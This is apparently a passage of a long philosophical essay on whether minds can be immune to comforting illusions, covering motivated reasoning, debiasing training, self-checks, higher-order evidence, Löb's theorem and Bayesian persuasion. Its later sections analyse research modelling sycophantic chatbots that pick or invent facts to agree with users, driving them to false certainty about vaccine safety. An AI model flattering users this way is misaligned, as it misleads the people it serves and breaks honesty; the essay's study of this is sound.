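| | Right when the answer is welcome | Right when it is unwelcome | Gap | All mistakes | Comforting mistakes |
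|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able person | 70 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 (63%) |
| More able person | 85 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 35 (70%) |

A more intelligent person makes fewer comforting mistakes. But she also makes fewer mistakes in the unwelcome direction, and the gap between the two is unchanged, so when she is wrong, she is more likely than a less intelligent person to be wrong in the direction she wanted.

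Stagnaro's results look much like this, and so do the overall results of *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), in which people in Austria, Germany and the UK took a difficult news quiz about immigration, climate change, inequality and controversial science. People with higher scores on an intelligence test, or more education, were better at recognising the truth even when it contradicted their opinions. But overall, intelligence did not change the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers.

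The exception was the science topic, which included public health and conspiracy theories. Better-educated people showed a larger gap there. When participants retook the quiz with a fairly reliable hint about each answer, the more intelligent were more inclined to discount science hints they disliked. Cefala and colleagues suggest that more able people held stronger opinions about science because it mattered more to their identity. If so, intelligence may not cause the extra bias directly, but more intelligent people still have it.

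These results support three separate claims about intelligence that people often confuse. Intelligence makes people more accurate on many tasks, including political ones. It usually makes little difference to how much their wishes bias their judgment. On a few subjects, probably those that clever people have most reason to care about, it is associated with stronger bias. Earlier studies that Cefala and colleagues cite, including one by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that people who did well on the cognitive reflection test were better at telling true news from false. That is good evidence of greater accuracy, but it doesn't by itself show whether their remaining errors are less one-sided.

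Ideological bias in reading data can shrink when the problem becomes easy enough. In two experiments, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed people a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms affected support for Islamic extremism, then showed it to them again with some help. Instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but supplying the percentages reduced it substantially. Yu and Opfer improved accuracy, though they did not specifically reduce bias, by drawing the numbers as shaded lines. Their participants were 75% more accurate with lines than with tables, whether or not the data suited their politics.

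Intelligence ought to help when it makes an answer obvious, as those percentages do. A good accountant will not persuade herself that a clear loss is a profit. But clever people also take on harder questions, and the businesswoman has to judge whether a slightly better month is the start of a recovery. She may do every calculation correctly and still have as much room for wishful thinking as someone with less ability and a simpler business.

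### Training people to be less biased

Teaching people about specific biases reduces those biases more than the effect of raw ability might suggest. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues had some people play a computer game that gave them practice and feedback on their own biases, and others watch an instructional video. The biases included the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already thinks. The games reduced bias by roughly a third immediately and by about a quarter two months later. The videos reduced it by a little under a fifth both times.

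In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed the common objection that people do well on a test straight after a lesson and then forget what they learned. They gave similar training to 290 graduate students, some before and some after an apparently unrelated business case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the tempting choice was to go ahead without looking for evidence against it. Students trained before the case were less likely to make that choice.

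This is encouraging because nothing reminded the students that anyone was studying their biases. But they had no stake in the imaginary company, and nobody has shown that an hour of training would work on someone who has a stake in the answer, like Clifford's shipowner. The training may also help least with the people who need it most. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people with the largest blind spot, those who thought themselves least biased, gained the least from training against a different bias.

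### Calling other people biased

When the businesswoman's sister says that the company is failing, the businesswoman might reply that her sister has always been a pessimist. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines such replies in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). The businesswoman can reasonably give her sister's opinion less weight if she has good reason to think both that her sister is biased and that she herself is not. But because of the blind spot, she would probably feel that her sister was the biased one even if she was biased herself. Ballantyne concludes that people can defend their controversial beliefs in this way less often than they suppose.

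The businesswoman would have better reason to doubt her sister's judgment if she had evidence that didn't depend on their disagreement. For example, her sister might have predicted the ruin of five other companies that are now doing well. Even then, the businesswoman would have to look just as hard at her own past forecasts.

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly gives a reason to be more forgiving. He understands bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard, such as accuracy. If the businesswoman is convinced that the company is recovering, she must think that her sister keeps reading the accounts as worse than they are. That is a systematic departure from the truth, so she must think her sister is biased, even if she knows nothing about her sister's motives. Her sister must think the same of her. On this view, two people can accuse each other of bias without either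 being vain or bad at introspection.

Similar reasoning explains why it is hard to find a bias in a belief one still holds. If the businesswoman decided that her forecast was ten points too high, she would lower it, and the old figure would no longer be her forecast. Even a perfectly rational person would therefore find bias more easily in other people's beliefs than in her own. This does not excuse the people in Pronin's surveys, though, because they were rating their general tendencies. A student can accept that she is as prone to wishful thinking as her classmates without giving up any particular belief.

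The main difference between these arguments is whether the businesswoman may use her own view of the company as evidence about who is biased. If she may, so may her sister, and at least one of them will be wrong about the company and therefore about who is misreading it. Otherwise, she has to treat her sister's opinion as a reason to doubt her own reasoning, and decide how much to doubt it.

### Vices that hide themselves

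Some faults make this sort of doubt especially unlikely. In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam describes epistemic vices, which are traits, attitudes or ways of thinking that get in the way of knowledge. He calls some of them stealthy because they also get in the way of their own discovery. A closed-minded person, for example, is bad at taking unwelcome evidence seriously, including evidence that she is closed-minded. Carelessness is easier to discover because a careless person can come across her own mistakes.

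One of Cassam's examples is the Israeli intelligence failure of 1973. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had strong evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but he still thought war was unlikely until just before it began. Zeira was clever, but on Cassam's account he was unwilling to reopen a question he had already settled, and being cleverer might only have given him better arguments against reopening it.

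A good analyst may misjudge one situation badly, so a single disaster may be weak evidence about a person's character. Cassam's point about detection doesn't depend on such evidence, because someone who is closed-minded about only one question will still have trouble seeing it while the question matters to her. He allows that people sometimes discover stealthy vices, for example after a shock or because someone they trust tells them. But the people with the largest blind spots in Scopelliti's study were also the most likely to ignore advice, so a trusted friend's warning may help them least.

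## Self-doubt: whether a mind can certify itself

After her sister's warning, the businesswoman decides to find out whether she is fooling herself. She goes back over the accounts, asks herself whether she has read them fairly, and concludes that she has. But she can test her judgment only by using that same judgment. According to the third premise of the argument against immunity, every mind that checks itself has this problem.

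### Checking a faculty with itself

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many are true, but checking them also relies on perception. Suppose a man looks out of his window and believes that he sees a goldfinch. If a friend checks by looking too, she is using perception herself. If she sets up a camera, someone has to look at the photographs. Even a science of ecology good enough to predict where every goldfinch will be would depend on facts that people had observed.

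Suppose we check a set of perceptual beliefs and find that 97% of them are true. We could argue from this record that perception is reliable, but nobody would accept the premises without already trusting perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. It differs from ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. He finds it plausible, though he admits he hasn't proved it, that any good argument for the reliability of memory, introspection or reasoning also has to rely on them somewhere.

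Alston nevertheless thinks that a circular argument can give someone a good reason to trust her senses. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch justifies her in believing that one is there, as long as she has no reason for doubt. She can then collect many such beliefs and infer from them that her eyesight is reliable, without having to establish this first. The argument could not persuade someone who distrusted perception. It also could not provide what Alston calls full reflective justification, which requires a further argument for every premise, because those arguments would soon have to assume that perception is reliable. Alston concludes that nobody can justify any belief this completely, although people can still know a great deal.

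This supports the third premise, because a mind would need something like full reflective justification to certify itself. It also means a mind's failure to certify itself is not evidence that it is unreliable.

*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting circular arguments as justification has worse consequences than Alston thought. Relying on them is dangerous because they can hide errors. A woman who tests her memory by comparing what she remembers with what she remembers having happened will get a perfect score, however bad her memory is. She would learn more from failing. If she remembers leaving her only umbrella in two places at the same time, she knows that at least one of the memories is wrong.

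Most everyday checks have a narrower aim. The businesswoman can compare her memory of last year's sales with her bank statements without first testing her eyesight or the bank's accuracy, because her hopes had no effect on what the bank printed. A check can be useful even if its source hasn't been proved reliable, but it must be able to give the right answer when the original belief is wrong.

### What passing a self-check is worth

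Suppose that 30% of a woman's comforting beliefs are biased. When she asks herself whether she has been fair, she flags only 20% of the biased beliefs, because the same wishes still affect her. She also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A friend who doesn't share her wishes flags 80% of the biased beliefs and wrongly flags the same number of sound ones. For 1,000 such beliefs, the results are as follows.

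| | Self-check | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Biased beliefs that pass, out of 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Sound beliefs that pass, out of 700 | 630 | 630 |
| Chance of bias after a pass | 240 in 870 (about 28%) | 60 in 690 (about 9%) |
| Chance of bias after a flag | 60 in 130 (about 46%) | 240 in 310 (about 77%) |

When a belief passes her own check, the chance that it is biased falls by only about two percentage points, but when it fails, the chance rises by 16. She should therefore take her suspicions much more seriously than her reassurances.

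Repeating a weak check helps her only if the repeats can catch biased beliefs that the first check missed. If every repetition had an independent 20% chance of catching a biased belief, with the same rate of false alarms, a belief would have to pass 13 times before she could trust it as much as one that had passed her friend's check once. But if the same wish makes her miss the same biased beliefs every time, and she clears the same sound ones, the chance that a belief she clears is biased stays at 28% however often she checks.

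A self-check can also be worse than useless. If her wishes made her especially lenient toward the beliefs they had produced, she might flag only 5% of the biased beliefs while still flagging 10% of the sound ones. Passing the check would then slightly raise the chance that a belief was biased, to 31%.

All these calculations assume that she knows how good the check is. If she thinks she catches 80% of her biased beliefs when she really catches 20%, she will put the chance that a belief is biased at 9% instead of 28% after it passes the check. To find out her true rate, she would need to know which of her past beliefs were biased, and she cannot learn that from the self-check. She also needs some evidence that her friend is as good a judge as she supposes.

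### The pilot who may lack oxygen

People sometimes get evidence about how well they are reasoning, which philosophers call higher-order evidence to distinguish it from evidence about the subject itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the standard example of a pilot, Aisha, who wonders whether her small, unpressurised plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her dials and maps make one answer about 99% likely, and she calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

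*Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008) gives an early version of the example. Elga thinks the pilot should become much less confident in her fuel calculation, even if it is perfect and the altitude has not affected her. Hypoxia, like a comforting illusion, is dangerous because it can feel good. A pilot short of oxygen may feel more relaxed and confident than usual, whereas carbon monoxide poisoning would make her feel ill.

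Oddly, the altitude matters to what Aisha believes about her fuel, even though it doesn't affect how much is in the tank. A friend on the ground who has the same readings and knows about the altitude has no reason to become less confident. Ordinary evidence usually has the same force for everyone with the same background information. For example, if a wall looks red, anyone who learns that a red light is shining on it has a reason to doubt the wall's colour. That observer can still see that she responded sensibly to the wall's appearance before she knew about the light, whereas Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion.

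*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a similar case in which the reasoning is purely logical. A volunteer for an experiment drinks some coffee and gets a practice question: if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, what must be true? She correctly answers that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell her that the coffee contained a drug. They say it affects 80% of people, who almost always get such puzzles wrong while feeling normal, and that the other 20% are immune.

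The volunteer might reason that Ferdinand is obviously not a bull, that her answer is therefore right, and that she must be immune. But she has seen videos of other volunteers confidently giving absurd answers, and they could have argued the same way. David Christensen concludes that she should lose confidence even if she really is immune, and that she has to partly set aside her reasons, although they are conclusive and she understood them correctly.

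Christensen extends this to an imaginary agent who is "cognitively perfect", meaning that she always grasps what follows from her evidence and how strongly it supports any hypothesis. She could still get powerful evidence that she had taken a drug that distorts reasoning. The evidence would be misleading, but rational people follow misleading evidence when they have no reason to think it misleading. She would have to become less sure of conclusions she had in fact reasoned out perfectly. Christensen accepts that this makes her epistemic position worse in one respect. An observer could therefore be immune to comforting illusions, in the sense of never acquiring any, and still have good reason to suspect it had some.

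### Whether correct reasoning may stand

If Aisha should be less confident, it is natural to think that her confidence should match how often she can expect such reasoning to be right, which is 50%. Christensen has defended principles of this kind, and Roger White has explored the idea of treating oneself like a thermometer. By this principle, if the businesswoman learned that only 40% of owners who saw signs of recovery in accounts like hers were right, she would have to lower her confidence in her forecast to about 40%, unless she had independent evidence that she was a better judge than they were. The bias blind spot would tempt her to assume that she was a better judge.

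It isn't always clear which record a person should use. The businesswoman could compare herself with all owners, with owners in her trade, or with owners who had ignored a sister's warning, and each group might have a different success rate. Alston notices a similar difficulty with perception. Someone who sees a nearby tree is using both her eyesight in general and her ability to recognise trees at close range, and the two may not be equally reliable.

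Thomas Kelly also objects that this sort of adjustment seems to forgive bad reasoning too easily. Suppose Aisha were flying lower, where pilots are right 80% of the time, and carelessly concluded that she didn't have enough fuel when her readings clearly supported the opposite. If she only had to match her confidence to her reliability, she could be 80% confident of her wrong answer and count as rational. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz avoid this by starting from the answer the evidence supports, whatever the person concluded. On their view, Aisha should be 80% confident that she has enough fuel. This better describes what would be rational, but she may be unable to follow it because she has misjudged what the evidence supports.

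Maria Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the idea that doubts about one's reasoning should override what the evidence supports. Rationality seems to require people to believe what their evidence entails. One could add an exception for people who have reason to think they have misjudged the evidence. But people could also have reason to think they have misapplied the exception, and would then need a further one. Either the exceptions go on forever or they end in a rule that holds even when people doubt they have applied it correctly. She asks, in effect, why the original rule could not hold in that way if any rule can.

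On this view, Aisha should stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Philosophers call this combination epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against one's own judgment. Michael Titelbaum thinks akrasia is never rational. He argues that a rational person cannot be wrong about what rationality requires in her situation, though she may be unsure which situation she is in. His position is close to that of philosophers who think Aisha may dismiss the doubt altogether if her original reasoning was correct.

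Horowitz points out that letting Aisha keep her confidence has a strange consequence. Suppose she makes 20 such calculations at the same altitude and trusts each answer. She could then count all 20 as correct without checking any against the fuel tank. If she had only an even chance of being right each time, she would get all 20 right less than once in a million attempts, so she could conclude that hypoxia does not affect her. This is plainly bad reasoning. It resembles the argument from perception's record that Alston defends, but Aisha has a specific reason to distrust her calculations, while people ordinarily have no such reason to distrust their eyesight.

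Suppose 100 pilots decide at this altitude that they have enough fuel, and about 50 of them are likely to be wrong. If they all keep going, about 50 planes will run out of fuel over the ocean, whereas if they all divert to a nearer airport, the 50 or so pilots who were right will lose some time. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield have pointed out that pilots who reasoned perfectly become less accurate by doubting themselves. But no pilot can tell from feeling clear-headed that she is one of them.

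Lasonen-Aarnio may be right that Aisha's readings still support her conclusion. But the calibration view is better advice for someone who wants to know whether she is deceiving herself, because people who reason badly usually think they are following the advice to trust good reasoning. Aisha can also lower her confidence without ignoring her evidence. González de Prado argues in *Dispossessing Defeat* that becoming cautious in response to misleading doubts about oneself is not a failure to respond properly to one's reasons.

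### Believing oneself reliably wrong

Someone can doubt her own opinion only so much while still holding it. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish unreliable faculties, which do not track the truth very well, from anti-reliable ones, which tend to get things positively wrong. Aisha's reasoning may be unreliable, since pilots at her altitude do no better than a coin toss. The drug in Christensen's example makes most people anti-reliable. If a puzzle had only two possible answers, a volunteer might work out her answer and then choose the other one. Her final answer would then usually be right, so she would no longer be anti-reliable.

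Egan and Elga argue that nobody can rationally and stably believe that she is reliably wrong about a subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives a short version of the argument. Call the businesswoman an anti-expert about her company's recovery if either she believes that it will recover and it won't, or she does not believe that it will recover and it will. Suppose that she is consistent and knows what she believes. The argument then has two cases:

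1. She believes that the company will recover. She can be an anti-expert only if it will not, so believing that she is one would commit her to believing that it won't recover. This contradicts what she already believes.
2. She does not believe that the company will recover. She can be an anti-expert only if it will, so believing that she is one would commit her to believing that it will recover. But she doesn't believe that.

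The same limit applies to degrees of belief. If she is 80% confident that the company will recover, and knows that she is, she has to put the chance that she is wrong at 20%. If she raised that chance to 60%, her confidence in the recovery would have to fall to 40%, and she would expect the company to fail. On a yes-or-no question, she can never think that the answer she favours is more likely to be wrong than right.

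So Egan and Elga advise someone with evidence that she is an anti-expert to change her mind. She can then believe that she used to be one. Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that a past fault gives the person no reason to change what she believes now. One possible answer is that the evidence arrives while the person still holds the old belief and gives her a reason to abandon it. The fault is in the past only after she does so.

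Changing one's mind does not always resolve self-doubt. Christensen imagines a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in it. A neurologist who has often seen the device work puts it on her own head and wonders whether her brain is in that state. Whichever answer she settles on, what she knows about the device gives her reason to accept the opposite, and Christensen says it isn't clear what she should believe.

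Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, argues that real people, unlike ideally consistent ones, can become more rational by believing that they are anti-experts. For example, a manager whose favourite job candidates nearly always turn out badly might still be charmed by the wrong people, but let a colleague choose because he believes his own judgment is reliably wrong.

The limit applies to believing that one is wrong, not to believing that one is biased. The businesswoman cannot consistently think both that her company will recover and that it probably won't. But she can think that it will recover and that she believes this mainly because she wants to, since a biased belief may still be true. Checking oneself for bias is therefore coherent, even if the check is weak.

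### What Löb's theorem shows

Mathematical logic has an exact result about whether a system can certify its own reasoning. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. If it includes enough arithmetic, mathematicians can use numbers as codes for its statements and proofs, so that some of its statements are in effect about what the system can prove. To certify all its proofs in advance, such a system would have to prove, for every statement P, that if the system proves P, then P.

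The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that no consistent system of this kind can prove that whatever it proves is true. By his theorem, a system that can prove "if this system proves P, then P" can already prove P. If a system could prove that whatever it proves is true, it could prove "if this system proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

The theorem follows from an earlier result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The proof has four steps:

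1. Suppose a system proves "if this system proves P, then P". Make a larger system by adding the axiom that P is false.
2. The larger system can prove that the original system does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
3. Adding the axiom could cause a contradiction only if the original system proved P. So the larger system can prove that it is itself consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the larger system must be inconsistent. This means that the original system does prove P.

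The theorem does not by itself show that no mind can certify that it is free of bias. A system's inability to prove that all its proofs are correct is not evidence that any of them are wrong. Ordinary arithmetic has the same limit, and hardly any mathematician suspects it of bias. An inconsistent system, however, can prove anything, including that all its proofs are correct.

Bias also usually comes from something other than faulty deduction. Clifford's shipowner may have made no error in deduction, but he chose badly what to think about and gave too much weight to the ship's past voyages. A machine can also compare its forecasts with what happened and find that they were ten percentage points too hopeful, which is consistent with the theorem. This comparison could be good evidence of bias, even though it would not prove that the machine's reasoning is sound in general.

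### Doubting everything

A critic could say that the argument against immunity defeats itself. It uses reasoning to show that people cannot certify their reasoning, so perhaps nobody should trust the argument either. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar paradox. Suppose Sam accepts a rule to become less confident when he has evidence that he is reasoning badly. He then gets evidence that he reasoned badly when he accepted this rule. Following the rule makes him doubt it. But once he doubts it, he may think he no longer has to follow it, and he loses his reason for doubting it. So he accepts the rule again, and the process starts over.

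Elga avoids this problem in his pilot example by assuming that hypoxia does not affect how the pilot responds to the news about hypoxia. In later work he suggests that some fundamental rules of reasoning must be exempt from the doubts they produce, though such an exemption can look arbitrary. Christensen instead says that Sam should keep following the rule even while he doubts it. Sam then escapes the loop, but he may have to hold beliefs that he suspects are irrational, a state called akrasia that most philosophers would like to avoid.

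The argument against immunity does not depend on either of them, because it concludes only that nobody can be certain from the inside that they have no comforting illusions. A person whose reasoning is reliable can follow the argument and accept its conclusion, and a person whose reasoning is unreliable should not be certain that she is free of illusions, whatever she thinks of the argument. She does not have to be certain that the argument is sound either, since someone who is 90% confident in it already accepts that she may be wrong about it.

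Her doubts also don't have to spread to everything she believes. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two rules. The first tells people to doubt any belief they have no independent reason to trust. It leads to general scepticism, because nobody can find a reason to trust all her faculties without using some of them. The second tells people to doubt a belief when they have independent reason to think it mistaken. Under this rule, the businesswoman should be careful about her forecast, because she has evidence that hopes distort forecasts, but that evidence gives her no reason to doubt that 7 times 8 is 56.

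Elga considers a harder case, in which a person's standards of reasoning may be at fault. A scholar tosses a coin to decide between graduate study at Harvard and Oxford. He goes to Oxford and comes to accept a philosophical distinction he would have rejected at Harvard on the same evidence. If Oxford made him, by his own standards, too lenient toward arguments that local experts favoured, he should become less confident. If instead the universities teach different standards and he applies the Oxford ones perfectly, Elga thinks he may keep his opinion and consider himself lucky to have gone to Oxford. Elga treats the worry that the scholar's standards might be wrong as the general sceptical worry that a set of beliefs can be perfectly coherent and still unjustified. Elga does not claim to have solved that problem.

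Clifford's shipowner might be in a similar position if he had learned his trade from people who treated a long record of safe voyages as proof that a ship was sound. They might have adopted that standard because it saved them money, but he could apply it honestly and consistently. If he examined his conscience, he would find that he had judged this ship as he judged every other. To discover that the standard was bad, he would have to know how often old ships with good records sink, which he could not learn by examining himself.

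## Selected evidence: how a perfect reasoner can be misled

Clifford's shipowner could ask an insurer or a surveyor how often old ships sink. Either would have to choose which facts to give him, and people can choose facts to please or persuade, which is the fourth premise of the argument against immunity. This would be a problem even for an owner who had no wishes about his ship. Economists and cognitive scientists have studied it using ideal Bayesian reasoners with no motive to prefer any belief. If selected evidence can mislead these reasoners, an observer needs more than rationality to be immune.

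### A judge who knows the prosecutor's plan

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a judge who initially thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. She minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

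If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If he runs an investigation that reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He gets the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
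| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 of them are innocent. She also knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. That knowledge doesn't help her, because when the evidence points to guilt, the defendant really is as likely to be guilty as not. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the chances are equal. If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the investigation slightly more accurate and lose very few convictions.)

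The judge is 50% confident that each person she convicts is guilty, and half of them are, so she has not been fooled. Her average belief also stays at its starting point of 30%, since her belief is 50% for 60% of defendants and zero for the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayes' rule places on a persuader, who can spread her beliefs in any way that keeps the same average. She is right about 70 of every 100 defendants, as she would be if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor's evidence has done her no good, because it has only replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions.

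The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting when her belief in the defendant's guilt reaches 50%. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, no investigation could raise the average fine. He would also gain less from a judge who demanded more certainty. His best plan is to design an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and as many innocent ones as her threshold allows, so his conviction rate is the share of defendants who are guilty (30%) divided by the threshold.

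| Confidence the judge requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 99%, only about one innocent defendant in 231 goes to prison. The prosecutor can very rarely make a perfect reasoner sure of something false, though he can easily change what she does when she is unsure.

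Unlike the prosecutor, the surveyor who lists only the sound timbers is hiding results he already has. A rational owner has some defence against this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts an argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that rational customers assume the worst about anything a firm leaves out, which gives firms a strong reason to disclose. If the owner knows that the surveyor examined 40 timbers, and the report mentions only 12, he should assume that the other 28 are rotten. He can't draw this conclusion without knowing that there were 40, and someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines usually doesn't know which facts it left out.

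### A conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled what happens when a persuader has no goal except to agree. Delusional spiralling is their term for growing confidence in a false belief over the course of a conversation. In their model, a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe talks to a bot, and each round has four steps:

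1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately gathers two facts that bear on the question. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one fact. In an impartial round, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it gives whichever report will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true.
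4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Suppose a perfect reasoner tells a chatbot that she has doubts about the flu shot. That day, the news reports that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and that a child had a severe allergic reaction to a shot. An impartial chatbot is equally likely to mention either story. A sycophantic one mentions the allergic reaction, or falsely says that the study did find a link. If she had said that vaccines were probably safe, the sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with that instead.

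In the simulations, vaccines are safe, and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic rounds from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. At each level they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user ever became at least 99% confident that vaccines were dangerous. They chose these settings arbitrarily, but report that other choices give the same overall pattern. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite measured sycophancy rates of between 50% and 70% for several leading models.

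The first user is naive. She assumes the bot is impartial, so after each report she multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the side it supports. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false belief once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, since 1.5 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 130. With an impartial bot, this almost never happened. It happened more often at every level of sycophancy, even when only a tenth of the rounds were sycophantic. When all of them were, half the users became certain of the falsehood. The other half presumably became certain of the truth, but with no better reason, because the bot was only repeating users' opinions back to them.

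False reports explain only part of this. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up reports at random, regardless of what the user said. It also led some users to false certainty, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every level. A random falsehood is as likely to correct a user's mistake as to support it, whereas a sycophantic bot becomes more likely to support the mistake as the user grows more confident and states it more often.

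Next, they limited the bot to true statements. It could still choose which of its two facts to report, but it could not invent one. The naive user did better, but the risk still rose with sycophancy, and at 10% sycophancy or more it was clearly higher than with an impartial bot.

When every round is sycophantic, the bot can support a user who says that vaccines are dangerous unless both of its facts point to safety, which happens 36% of the time. She therefore hears support for her false opinion 64% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial bot. If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears support for that 84% of the time. Together, these figures mean that the reports will usually support the falsehood once she is more than about 71% confident of it. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to take her past that point.

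If the conversation could go on indefinitely, she would have about a 15% chance of reaching false certainty with these settings, compared with about 0.8% if the bot were impartial. Both percentages are calculated from the model, and Chandra and colleagues do not report them.

Strong enough evidence from elsewhere can correct her belief. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, reaches the same conclusion about sycophantic conversations in general. But once she is over 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous, at odds of about 130 to 1, she would need a fact about 130 times as likely if vaccines are safe as if they are dangerous just to become undecided again.

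### Warning the user

An informed user knows exactly how the bot works but not how often it is sycophantic. At first she considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After each reply she revises her beliefs about vaccines and about the bot together. Chandra and colleagues tested her with a bot that could invent facts and one that could not, and compared each with an impartial bot:

| User | What the bot may say | Levels of sycophancy that clearly raised the risk |
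|---|---|---|
| Naive | Anything | 10% and above |
| Naive | True statements only | 10% and above |
| Informed | Anything | 10% to 50% |
| Informed | True statements only | 20% and above |

The informed user reached false certainty much less often than the naive one. When the bot could say anything, her risk also started to fall once sycophancy reached about 60%, because constant agreement is easy to detect. While she is undecided, she states each opinion about half the time, so an impartial bot should support what she has just said in about half the rounds. It would do so ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries, whereas a completely sycophantic bot always would. After a few rounds with such a bot, she concludes that its replies carry no information about vaccines, and her belief stays near 50%. A less sycophantic bot can still mislead her, because she rightly concludes that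 some of its reports are informative.

A bot limited to true statements is harder to catch, since it can't agree with the user when both facts go against her. With an undecided user, it would support what she had just said about 74% of the time even if it were sycophantic in every round, and it would do so ten times in a row only about one time in 20. This is probably why Chandra and colleagues found that the truthful bot misled the informed user more often than one that could make things up. Combining the two remedies therefore gave worse results than the warning alone, though both were better than leaving her naive.

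Undecided users are also in the best position to notice sycophancy, because they are more likely to see the bot agree with both sides. A confident user nearly always states the same opinion, so she rarely sees this, and the bot's repeated agreement could simply mean that she is right.

### Whether ideal Bayesians are vulnerable

The title of the paper by Chandra and colleagues says that even ideal Bayesians are vulnerable. The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, goes further by claiming a formal proof, but the researchers ran simulations and did not prove a theorem. The Decoder's article does warn that real users are likely to behave very differently from the model.

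The naive user is an odd example of an ideal reasoner. She applies Bayes' rule perfectly but assigns zero probability to the bot flattering her, so no amount of agreement can make her suspicious. She resembles the shipowner who thought a surveyor was careful when the surveyor passed every ship. Chandra and colleagues say that their ideal users set an upper limit on how well real people can be expected to resist. That is reasonable for the informed user but not true of the naive one, because someone who knew nothing about probability but distrusted chatbots would do better than she does.

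The model's assumptions imply a simple limit on how badly the informed user can go wrong, although Chandra and colleagues do not derive it. The limit applies if she starts out undecided about vaccines, her account of how the bot works is correct, and the bot's rate of sycophancy is drawn from the probability distribution she assigns to it. It concerns all possible conversations that end when she first becomes 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

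1. She started at even odds, so she can be 99% confident only if the conversation is at least 99 times as likely when vaccines are dangerous as when they are safe.
2. This is true of each of these conversations, so it is also true of all of them together. If a is the chance of having one of them when vaccines are safe, and b is the chance when vaccines are dangerous, then b is at least 99 × a.
3. No probability can be greater than 1, so b is at most 1, and a is at most 1/99.

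If vaccines are safe, she will become 99% confident that they are dangerous in at most about 1% of conversations, however long they last. This holds however clever the bot is, as long as she knows its strategy. The same reasoning gives the limit of one innocent defendant in 231, because the judge started at odds of 3 to 7 rather than even odds, and 3/7 divided by 99 is 1/231.

Statisticians know a more general version of this result as Ville's inequality. It concerns a quantity S that starts at 1, never becomes negative and on average neither rises nor falls from one step to the next, like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) writes the inequality as

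P(S ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

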